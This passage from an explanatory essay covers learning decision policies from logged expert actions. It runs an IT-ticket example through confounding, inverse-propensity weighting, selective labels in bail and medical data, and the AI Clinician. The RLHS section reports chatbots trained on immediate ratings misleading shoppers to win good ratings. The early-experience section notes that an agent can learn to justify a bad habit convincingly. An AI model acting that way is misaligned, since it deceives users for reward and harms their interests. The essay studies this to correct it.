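The method fails when an action affects the outcome by a route that the early measures miss. Suppose engineers start giving failing services more memory. The next day, memory use looks steady in 90% of cases, so the index predicts 90% success. But the programs are still leaking memory and only take longer to run out, and half of the services fail within 30 days. An agent that maximized the index would choose extra memory as readily as a real fix. Athey and colleagues describe the same problem with clickbait. Clicks may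 predict purchases for informative ads, but a misleading ad can attract clicks from people uninterested in the product. They recommend adding measures that cover other routes, such as time spent on the seller's website. For the memory leak, the company could also record how fast memory use is growing.

The error is smaller if the data behind the index already include the action. For simplicity, leave out the background facts, and let $\rho$ be the share of cases that got the action and $\rho(S)$ that share among cases with early measures $S$. If only surrogacy fails, Athey and colleagues show that

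$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\mu(S, 1) - \mu(S, 0)\big)\, \frac{\rho(S)\,(1 - \rho(S))}{\rho\,(1 - \rho)}\right],$$

where $\mu(S,1)$ and $\mu(S,0)$ are the expected outcomes with and without the action. Suppose half the tickets get a fix, and fixes carry a hidden risk that lowers their success rate by 20 points whatever the memory reading. The true advantage of a fix is then 20 points. The fraction in the formula is $0.09/0.25 = 0.36$, so the index overstates the advantage by $0.36 \times 20$, or about 7 points. If the company had built the index only from services that nobody had repaired, it would have missed the hidden risk completely and estimated an advantage of 40.

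The index can also be misleading if something unrecorded influences both the early measures and the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change to an online service could raise users' engagement in the short term but lower the number who stay. Both this paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develop corrections for such hidden influences.

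## Why can joined outcomes still mislead?

A company could still draw the wrong conclusion after joining every ticket to its correct 30-day result, without the linkage errors or early cut-offs that affect real joins. Each result shows only what happened after the action the engineer chose, and engineers base that choice on the fault. If they save fixes for the hardest faults, fixes will look worse than they are. The original ticket example avoids this problem by assuming that engineers use restarts and fixes on the same mix of faults.

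### When the better action has the worse record

Take a new log in which 60% of faults are mild and 40% are severe. The engineers can tell them apart, but the log has no column for severity. They fix the cause of 10% of mild faults and 80% of severe ones, and restart the service for the rest. For 1,000 tickets, the results are:

| | Restarts | Fault stays away after a restart | Fixes | Fault stays away after a fix |
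|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild faults | 540 | 486 (90%) | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| Severe faults | 80 | 16 (20%) | 320 | 192 (60%) |
| All faults | 620 | 502 (81%) | 380 | 249 (66%) |

Fixes work better than restarts for both mild and severe faults, but the overall success rate is 15 percentage points higher for restarts. This is because 84% of the fixes went to severe faults, compared with 13% of the restarts. Statisticians call this confounding, where something, in this case severity, influences both the choice of action and the result. When the overall comparison is the reverse of the comparison within every group, it is known as Simpson's paradox.

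The company sees only the bottom row. Collecting a million tickets would make the 81% and the 66% more precise, but it wouldn't bring either closer to the true rates, which are 62% of faults kept away by always restarting and 81% by always fixing.

| Policy | Share of fixes | Fault stays away for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers | 38% | 75% |
| Copy every ticket | 38% | 69% |
| Copy only the tickets whose fault stayed away | 33% | 68% |
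| Maximize the joined result | 0% | 62% |
| Always fix | 100% | 81% |

The clone does worse than the engineers because it can't direct its fixes to the severe faults, which is the hidden-context problem from imitation learning. Filtering and maximizing do even worse than the clone, although they use the right outcome and every log entry is correct. The engineers acted on information the log leaves out, so Russo's guarantee that filtering on the true objective is harmless doesn't apply.

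If the log did record severity, the company could compare the actions separately for mild and severe faults and average the results, weighted 60 to 40, which gives the correct 62% and 81%. It would still have to check whether the engineers were also responding to something else.

### Estimating a new policy from old tickets

Inverse-propensity weighting is a standard way to make this correction when the log has many columns. The propensity is the probability that the people in the log would take a given action in a given situation, written $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$. To estimate how well a new policy $\pi$ would do, the method computes

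$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the joined result of ticket $i$. A ticket counts for more if the new policy would take the recorded action more often than the engineers did.

Suppose the company has added severity to the log and wants to evaluate a policy of always fixing, which nobody has ever followed. Engineers fixed one mild fault in ten, so each of those tickets represents ten mild faults and gets a weight of 10. They fixed 80% of severe faults, so each of those tickets gets a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$. Restarts get a weight of zero. With these weights, the 57 mild successes and 192 severe ones add up to $570 + 240 = 810$ out of 1,000 tickets, giving the correct success rate of 81% for the policy.

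One of the method's two assumptions is that there is no hidden context, meaning that among tickets with the same recorded situation, the engineer's choice is unrelated to how the fault would respond. Without the severity column, every fix gets the same weight of $1/0.38$ and the estimate is 66%, the same misleading figure as the raw average, and the company could not detect the error from the calculation.

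The other assumption, called positivity, is that for each kind of fault, the engineers sometimes took the action the new policy would take. If they had never fixed a mild fault, the 600 mild tickets would add nothing to the sum, and the estimate for always fixing would be 24%. A common variant that divides by the total of the weights instead of by $N$ would give 60%, which looks more plausible but describes only severe faults.

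Rare actions also make the estimate unreliable. If engineers fixed 1% of mild faults, six tickets would each carry a weight of 100, and a single extra failure among them would lower the estimate by 10 percentage points. Statisticians measure the effect of uneven weights with the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. In this example, the log's 326 fixes are about as informative as 17 equally weighted tickets. A developer can cap the largest weights to steady the estimate, but this underrepresents the rare cases.

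### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

Positivity is especially doubtful when the expert's decision determines whether an outcome exists. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and defined it as one in which past human decisions determine which outcomes are on record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) quotes their definition.

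A model trained on the available outcomes estimates a narrower probability than its developers may think. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) write the intended target as $P(Y = 1 \mid X)$, the probability of the outcome given the facts of the case. The model instead learns $P(Y = 1 \mid X, D = 1)$, where $D = 1$ means that the expert made the decision that reveals the outcome. For example, a model trained on tickets whose cause engineers investigated learns how often a cause turns up when an engineer already suspects one.

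The cases that experts find easiest to rule out may never get an outcome, and reweighting the other cases can't make up for them. A decision rule with a fixed cutoff makes this worse. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) cites a result that such a rule can leave every later policy trained on its data worse than the best one. For example, if a bank refuses everyone below a certain score, it has no repayment records for those applicants and can't tell from its data whether the cutoff was too strict.

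In bail decisions, the missing outcome may not even look missing. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the defendants who were denied bail failed to appear in court, because they were already in jail. A model that takes the records literally will learn that people whom judges considered too risky to release are extremely reliable. The researchers compared five ways of handling such defendants, none of which anyone can verify from the records:

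| Treatment of detained defendants | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded appearance | All of them would have come to court if free |
| Count every one as a failure to appear | None of them would have come |
| Leave them out | Judges in effect chose whom to detain at random |
| Leave them out and weight the others by inverse propensity | The data includes everything that influenced release, and everyone had some chance of it |
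| Copy the outcomes of similar released defendants | The data captures the similarities that matter |

The choice among these treatments changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model. Inverse-propensity weighting made almost no difference compared with leaving out the detained defendants. There may have been little bias to correct, or the bias may have come from facts outside the data, which weighting can't address. Accuracy on held-out cases doesn't resolve this, because those cases have the same gaps.

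### Learning from lenient and strict judges

Experts who disagree can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to compare an algorithm with judges in about 758,000 New York City cases. The courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released many more defendants than others.

Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 12 fail to appear, while strict judges release 80, of whom 10 fail to appear. Defendants are assigned to judges at random, so the two groups of 100 are alike. An algorithm then identifies the ten riskiest of the 90 defendants the lenient judges released. If five of those ten are among the 12 who failed to appear, jailing all ten would leave 80 people free, of whom seven fail to appear, compared with ten of the 80 released by the strict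 judges. The outcomes of all 90 are on record, so this comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done.

This works only for policies that jail more people than the lenient judges did. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate results under several assumptions about what the judges had seen. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

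*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, describes the judges' mistakes. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than starting with the riskiest. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses.

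A model trained to predict the judges' decisions, with no information about outcomes, did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves. This is probably because the model averages out the inconsistencies of individual judges, as with the chess models that beat their sources.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) criticizes the procedure of adding detentions to a lenient judge's decisions as "heuristic". Another objection is that judges may have goals other than preventing the outcome the algorithm predicts, which researchers call the omitted-payoff problem. For example, a judge may correctly predict that a defendant is risky but release them because they have young children. This is less of a worry for the New York decisions than for sentencing, because the law restricted what those judges could consider. Kleinberg and colleagues also found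 that the gains remained in checks involving defendants' employment and marital status.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) re-examines the same records with weaker assumptions. Its method, set out in general form in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024), uses differences between judges to limit how risky the detained defendants could have been. For example, if lenient judges release 90% of a group of similar defendants, and 18% of the whole group are released and fail to appear, then between 18% and 28% would have failed to appear had everyone been released, depending on the other 10%. If a strict judge releases 70% of the same kind of group, and 10% of the whole group are released and fail to appear, the 30% detained must include between 8 and 18 percentage points of would-be failures.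 Between 27% and 60% of the defendants that judge detained would therefore have failed to appear.

The method then tests whether any extra information the judge might have had could explain the decisions. Of the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 20% made systematic mistakes that no such information could justify. This conclusion depends on assumptions about which facts can affect a judge's goals, as opposed to the judge's predictions. It is also more modest than the original study's conclusion. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, replacing the judges who make systematic mistakes is an improvement, but whether to replace every judge's decisions depends on how one weighs jailing against crime.

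A simulated gain also depends on people following the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report on the first randomized field trial of a risk score for judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. The trial used a simpler score than the New York algorithm, and a separate analysis found that the score's recommendations alone were less accurate than the judges' decisions. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how good the New York algorithm was, but it does show that evidence for one algorithm doesn't transfer to another.

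### Heart attacks in patients whom doctors didn't test

Sometimes a later event provides information that the original decision left missing. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) uses such events to study emergency patients who might have had a blockage in the heart's arteries. Doctors could order a stress test or examine the arteries directly. Untested patients have no test result, and their doctors may have had good reasons for not testing them that the records don't mention.

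The researchers trained a model to predict which patients would benefit from testing, then looked for untested patients whose predicted risk was high. They followed these patients' records after the visit for heart attacks, other serious heart problems and deaths. If the doctors had had reassuring information that the model lacked, the patients should have been fine. But many had serious events, at a rate high enough to suggest that doctors had missed cases that needed testing. The doctors also tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from it.

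This gets around part of the problem that Mullainathan and Obermeyer pointed out in 2017, which is that records show a diagnosis only if a doctor made one. A death is recorded whether or not anyone ordered a test. But a heart attack in an untested patient doesn't prove that a test would have prevented it. To find out whether testing helped, the researchers compared emergency-room shifts with more and less testing, much as the bail study compared lenient and strict judges. High-risk patients did better afterward if they arrived during shifts with more testing, but low-risk patients didn't.

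The ticket company could do something similar. If an engineer closes a ticket without looking for a cause, the "cause found" column stays empty, but a major outage of the same service two weeks later would be evidence that there was a cause to find. The company could then check whether services had fewer outages when the engineer on duty happened to be one who investigates more often.

### Treating agreement as an outcome

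When experts almost never make the decision that would reveal an outcome, there is little disagreement to use, so De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' agreement instead. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions. For cases with a predicted chance below 5% of getting the decision that reveals the outcome, they assume the experts are right and fill in the outcome the experts evidently expected. Inverse-propensity weighting can then handle the remaining cases, since each had a reasonable chance of being observed.

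They tested this on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome is whether the authorities remove the child from home within two years. That outcome is known only for the calls they investigate. On the real data, filling in labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because the model could confidently predict very few of the decisions not to investigate.

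The method did much better on partly artificial data. A model trained only on observed outcomes gave high risk scores to some children whom staff had confidently and correctly ruled out, and the added labels corrected this. However, the researchers built this data so that the confident decisions were always correct. The test therefore shows only that the method can pass on expert knowledge when the experts have it.

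Most organizations also record only one expert's opinion on each case. A model may predict a decision confidently because every expert would make it, or because one expert handles all the cases of that type, such as those on the night shift. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) distinguish these explanations by estimating how much a prediction would change if one expert's cases counted slightly more. They assume experts agree on a case only if no single expert has much influence on the prediction. On the hotline data, this approach made the model more precise for children whom staff considered at high risk but whose risk the removal label didn't fully capture.

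None of this helps if the experts share a mistaken belief. Suppose every engineer thinks "connection timed out" is harmless and restarts the service 98% of the time without investigating. The method would record all those tickets as having no underlying cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can come from shared errors or biases and that the data alone can't rule this out.

Such errors tend to last, because an engineer who never investigates timeouts never learns that some have a cause. Agreement is more trustworthy when it has another explanation, such as a law that makes certain defendants ineligible for release, or when the experts once had feedback that the log doesn't contain. For example, a team's habit of not investigating timeouts is more trustworthy if the team first investigated every timeout for a year than if it inherited the habit.

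### Reporting a range instead of one number

If the data can't determine an answer, an analyst can report every answer that fits the data. In the log without severity, 249 of the 1,000 tickets were successful fixes. Nobody knows how fixes would have done on the 620 restarted tickets, so always fixing would keep between 24.9% and 86.9% of faults away. For always restarting, the range is 50.2% to 88.2%. Each range contains the true rate, but the two overlap too much to help the company choose.

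A narrower range requires an assumption about how different the unseen outcomes can be. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, limits the difference in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If $p$ is the success rate among the observed cases, the rate among otherwise similar hidden cases has to lie between

$$\frac{p}{p + \Gamma(1-p)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma p}{1 - p + \Gamma p}.$$

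At $\Gamma = 1$ the hidden cases are just like the observed ones, which is the assumption of no hidden context. At $\Gamma = 2$ an observed rate of 50% allows a hidden rate anywhere from 33% to 67%. Applying the same limit to the tickets gives:

| Assumed limit | Always fix | Always restart |
|---|---|---|
| $\Gamma = 1$ | 66% | 81% |
| $\Gamma = 2$ | 55–74% | 76–84% |
| $\Gamma = 10$ | 35–84% | 62–87% |
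| No limit | 25–87% | 50–88% |
| True value | 81% | 62% |

With a limit of 2, the ranges don't overlap, so the company would wrongly conclude that restarts are better even allowing for some confounding. Neither range contains the true value. The ranges start to overlap at a limit of about 2.2, and both contain the true value only at about 9.5. The company can't tell from the data which limit is right, so it would have to ask its engineers how much they take severity into account, or recover some of the missing facts.

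Mansouri also works out which missing outcomes to recover first. He studies the average size of a model's worst errors, and gives an example of two models with identical records in which either could be much worse than the other, depending on outcomes nobody has seen. His rule favors checking cases where the outcome is uncertain and would change the measured error a lot, relative to the cost of checking. He tested the rule on loans by hiding known repayments. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when outcomes were picked at random.

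A wide range can still be enough for some decisions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that affect two groups of people. Without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing, they can sometimes prove that an algorithm in use is inferior and construct another that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. To give single estimates of the best available trade-offs, they must assume that, among people with the same recorded attributes, the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones.

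Other recent work uses ranges to choose a treatment. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) sets the limits of its ranges using a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment people get, like the random assignment of judges. In its simulations, as confounding grew, one method that assumed no hidden confounding fell to about 57% agreement, and two others fell to about 70%. The methods based on ranges stayed close to the best a cautious rule could do, although that best also declined as the ranges widened. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) compares sequences of treatments by their worst possible average outcome and gives a medical example in which allowing for confounding changes the preferred sequence.

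### The AI Clinician and the treatment of sepsis

The best-known attempt to learn a medical policy from joined outcomes combines these problems. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a system called the AI Clinician to choose doses for two of the treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatments were intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

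The researchers trained the system on records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions, divided into four-hour steps. It sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It got a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not, an outcome doctors couldn't see when they chose the doses. On separate records of about 79,000 admissions, the researchers estimated that its policy would do better than the doctors' decisions. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses it recommended. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressors than the doctors gave.

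The ticket log shows how confounding could produce the finding about matching doses. The agent that always restarts is the worst policy in the example, yet 81% of faults did not come back when the engineers did what it recommends, compared with 66% when they did something else. This happened because the engineers departed from its advice mainly when faults were severe. Doctors may likewise give unusual doses to the patients who are already doing worst. The AI Clinician had many measurements of each patient's condition, which reduces this problem, but it can't have had everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

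The estimate of the policy's value used a form of inverse-propensity weighting, which multiplies the weights across a sequence of decisions. The records cover up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 steps. If doctors agreed with the system half the time at each step, independently, they would agree at all 18 steps for about one patient in 260,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the few patients whose treatment came closest to the system's recommendations. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses sepsis to illustrate both this danger and that of leaving out facts that influenced the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and disputed that it had learned the best treatment.

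Ranges offer little help over so many steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method that allows for hidden context in sequences of decisions, including a demonstration on sepsis care. The comparison between policies held up even with $\Gamma$ above 5 if hidden context could affect only one decision, but if it could affect every decision, the ranges grew exponentially with the number of steps and were uninformative at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.5.

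Later evaluations have been mixed. Festor and colleagues (2022), a group that included some of the system's developers, asked clinical experts to define four kinds of hazardous decision. The AI Clinician made fewer than doctors did of three kinds, with no significant difference in the fourth. This is evidence that its advice is usually not reckless, but it doesn't show that the advice saves lives. In *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* (2024), Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations of reinforcement learning on a public sepsis dataset. The methods' ranking depended on how the researchers defined the reward and estimated a policy's value, and a random policy sometimes scored higher than learned policies.

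CLOVERS, a randomized trial reported in 2023, tested something close to the AI Clinician's general advice. US hospitals assigned 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure either to less fluid and earlier vasopressors or to more fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home, a difference chance could easily explain. The AI Clinician tailors its doses to each patient, so it could still be better than either fixed approach. But the trial provides no evidence that the AI Clinician's average recommended shift, toward less fluid and more vasopressors, would by itself have saved many lives.

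## What can be done when later outcomes cannot be obtained?

If the company never monitored its services after closing a ticket, and no other system recorded which faults came back, it has no outcomes to add to the old log. It can still try out other actions, simulate their consequences, question its engineers or run a trial on new tickets, but only the trial measures what has happened by day 30. It can also copy the engineers' habits without evidence that they work.

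### Trying what the expert didn't do

A demonstration shows only what followed the action the expert took. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect some of the missing outcomes by letting the agent try other actions. At each recorded state $s_i$, the agent, a language model in training, proposes several actions $a_i^j$ that differ from the expert's. It carries out each one, and the researchers record the next state $s_i^j$ without scoring it. For example, if an agent learning to book flights enters an impossible date, the next state is a page with an error message.

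The researchers use these trials in two ways. In implicit world modeling, the model learns to predict what each action leads to, by minimizing

$$L_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta\big(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j\big),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the text of the next state. The same model then trains on the expert's actions, so it already has some knowledge of what the buttons do when it learns which ones to press.

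In self-reflection, the model receives the expert's action, the alternatives and the state that each produced, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action $a_i$:

$$L_{\text{SR}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta\big(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i\big).$$

In a shopping task with a $20 budget, the expert might click on a $15 blue shirt and the agent might try a $30 red one. The explanation would be that the red shirt is over budget, a lesson that applies to other purchases too.

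Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on eight sets of tasks with three small models. These are the success rates for the largest, Llama-3.1-8B (for SearchQA, the figure is a score for the accuracy of the answers):

| Tasks | Cloning | Predicting next states | Explaining the expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory experiments) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
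| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| BFCLv3 (using software tools) | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| SearchQA (questions that need several searches) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat cloning for every model on every set of tasks. The largest gain was in WebShop, where predicting next states raised the smallest model's score from 41.8% to 60.2%. The benefit remained after reinforcement learning. In WebShop, the same model then reached 92.2% if it had first learned to predict next states, and 82.0% if it had been trained only by cloning.

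A control experiment suggests that seeing the consequences matters. Zhang and colleagues had the 8B model explain the expert's actions without showing it any alternatives or their results. Training on these explanations lowered its WebShop success rate from 47.3% to 25.0%, and its ALFWorld rate from 80.5% to 74.2%. The researchers attribute the drops to the model inventing facts to support the expert's choice and then learning from them.

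The control removed both the alternatives and their consequences, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the consequences. In another comparison, the researchers trained the model to prefer the expert's action over the alternatives without showing it what any of these actions led to. This raised WebShop success to 53.1%, compared with about 58% for the two main methods. Training soon broke down, so the 53.1% comes from the best version before that point. The alternatives alone seem to help somewhat, and their consequences seem to add more.

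### Immediate effects can justify a bad habit

For the company's agent, the next state would show that a restart brings the service back within a minute, while a fix leaves it down for hours. These next states would look the same in World A and World B, so the two-worlds argument still applies to any training method that uses only them.

Self-reflection could even strengthen the habit, because Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to justify whatever action the expert took. On the ticket data, the model would correctly write that a restart gets users back to work sooner, and the agent would learn to restart and to give a convincing reason for it.

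The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because most of the demonstrations were good. Those for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld were optimal. For Tau-Bench, the researchers kept only attempts that had earned full reward, and for the WebShop explanations they kept only tasks completed in fewer than 15 steps. Training used no rewards, but the researchers had already used information about outcomes to choose some of the data.

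*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains agents on explanations they write after a whole attempt, so they can learn even from a group of attempts that all failed. These explanations cover the whole task rather than only the next step, but a ticket's task ends when the ticket closes, so they would still miss what happened afterward.

Sometimes a company can make the later outcome appear sooner. If it replays a month of recorded traffic to a test copy of the service in a few hours, a memory leak that a restart only postponed may show up in the next state. This works for faults that depend on the software and its load, but not for faults such as disk wear. The agent also needs a setting where it can make mistakes safely and return to the same starting point, such as a test server, so the method doesn't work with patients.

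### Ratings after a simulated outcome

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The rater usually judges an answer before seeing its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a chatbot for raising people's expectations, whether or not things turn out well. In their remedy, hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user would do with the advice and what would happen next. The rater sees this simulated outcome before judging the advice.

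They tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which of three products has it. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

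The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, with a language model as the rater in both cases. They then had 200 people shop with one version or the other:

| | Immediate ratings | Ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
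| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who chose to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

The two versions were equally popular in ratings collected at the end of the conversation, so a company with only those ratings would have seen no difference between them.

A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to produce this benefit. The chatbot can affect what a customer expects, but if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, exaggerating them doesn't raise its score. Liang and colleagues replaced their large simulator with the small model they were training, which simulated outcomes less accurately. The average score in simulated shopping fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

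The simulation's omissions do matter, though. In one test, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The simulated customers in training had found out whether their purchase was suitable, but not what else they could have bought, so training did little to reward mentioning the cheaper model.

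Shopping is also an easy case, because a product table records whether a television has 8K resolution, whereas the ticket company doesn't know the 30-day result of a restart. A simulator that has learned from manuals that restarts rarely last would lead the agent to fix every fault. That keeps 90% of faults away in World A but only 50% in World B, where copying the engineers gives 82%. The simulated outcomes would look like data, but they would only reflect what the simulator had learned about restarts in general.

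Training the simulator on the company's own log can cause a different error. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) analyzes simulators that choose a conversation's outcome before the agent acts, based on how often each outcome occurs in the log. In its example, the old agent made two recommendations equally often, one that worked 20% of the time and one that worked 80% of the time, so the simulator learned a success rate of 50%. A new agent that always makes the better recommendation should succeed 80% of the time, but the simulator still predicts 50%. For the ticket log, such a simulator would predict same-day closure for 88% of tickets, whether the agent always restarted (the true figure is 95%) or always fixed the cause (the true figure is 60%).

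### Asking for reasons

The company can ask its engineers why they restart services so often. Their reasons can be more useful than the extra choices that DAgger collects, because the company may be able to check those reasons against its existing records.

For example, an engineer might say that the network drops out for a minute most nights and that a restart clears the stuck connections. If that is right, the network logs should show interruptions just before most of the tickets. Finding them would be good evidence for World B, even without any recorded 30-day results. If the engineer instead says that the manager counts same-day closures, the habit is weak evidence about which action lasts longer. If the engineer mentions phone calls from the data center about failing disks, the company has found hidden context that it can start to record.

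Experts can also be sincere but wrong about their reasons. Someone who has never seen a fault return may fluently explain why restarts work, much as the model in Zhang and colleagues' control experiment did. The company should therefore give more weight to a reason that leads to a checkable prediction than to one that only sounds plausible. An expert who can't give any reason may still be right, as some of the cooking methods below show.

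### Marking what nobody knows

A company that has to train on the old log can at least record which results are missing. It could label each action's later outcome as good, bad or unknown, and train the agent to predict the label along with the action. The agent would then pass a ticket to a person before taking an action whose outcome it labels unknown and that could cause serious harm.

If the agent referred every ticket marked as having an unknown outcome, it would refer all 1,000 in the log, because none has a known 30-day result. The company also has to test how much damage the action could do and whether anyone could undo it. The agent would then refer a request to delete a customer's data to a person, but not a request to restart an internal calendar.

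A reviewer who sees only what the agent saw may add little. *Future-as-Label* (2026) similarly argues that language models judging other models' predictions reinterpret the same information and can pass on their own biases, whereas an outcome that arrives later is new evidence. An engineer from the same team who reviews a proposed restart will probably approve it, for the same reasons that led the team to prefer restarts. Review helps more if the reviewer can look up something the agent can't, or has to check the service again after 30 days, which also starts to produce the missing data.

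### Creating the outcomes with a small trial

The company can get 30-day results for new tickets by randomly choosing a restart or a fix for each one and checking the service a month later. The random choice keeps severe faults from ending up mostly in one group, as they did when the engineers chose.

A small trial is enough to detect a large difference. With about 20 tickets for each action, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the 40-point gap between the actions at the usual 5% significance level. Of those 40 tickets, about 28 would stay fixed in either world. With the engineers' usual choices, about 23 would stay fixed in World A and 33 in World B, so the trial would cause about five extra returns at worst. Switching to the better action afterward would prevent 320 returns per 1,000 tickets in World A and 80 in World B.

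The engineers should be able to withdraw a ticket before the random choice if they know something important about it, such as that a disk is failing. The result then applies only to the kinds of tickets that remain in the trial.

Trials in medicine give a sense of how often such tests overturn an accepted practice. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 trials, of which 1,644 tested practices already in use. In 396 of these, about a quarter, the practice was no better than an older or lesser form of care. For instance, national guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more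 side effects. *The frequency of medical reversals*, which covers cancer journals, found a lower share, 64 of 495 trials of established practices.

Researchers are more likely to test practices they have doubts about, so the share of what doctors do that is useless may be less than a quarter. But many trained people supported the practices that failed, so such support doesn't guarantee that a practice works.

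Trials are much less practical when the harm is rare. Suppose a precaution cuts the risk of a serious outage from 2 in 1,000 tickets to 1 in 1,000. To detect that reduction with the same reliability, the company would need about 23,500 tickets with the precaution and as many without it. If the harm takes years to appear, the company might shorten the wait with a surrogate index, but it would have to rely on that method's assumptions.

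### The case for copying without understanding

Habits that protect against rare or slow harm are the hardest to test. Joseph Henrich, who studies the evolution of human culture, argues that people are often right to copy such habits without knowing what they do. His best-known example, excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, is how people prepare cassava, a starchy root.

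Bitter varieties of cassava release cyanide when eaten. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. The work takes up about a quarter of the women's day. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but it would leave enough poison to cause goiter, nerve damage or paralysis after years. A cook who only boiled the roots would save time and see nothing wrong. Even when people did fall ill, they would struggle to connect the illness with a food they had eaten for years.

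This is the ticket problem with the roles reversed. The shortcut's immediate results look good, but the inherited habit is better. An agent rewarded for food that tastes good and makes nobody sick that day, and penalized for labor, would learn to skip the extra steps, while a clone would keep them.

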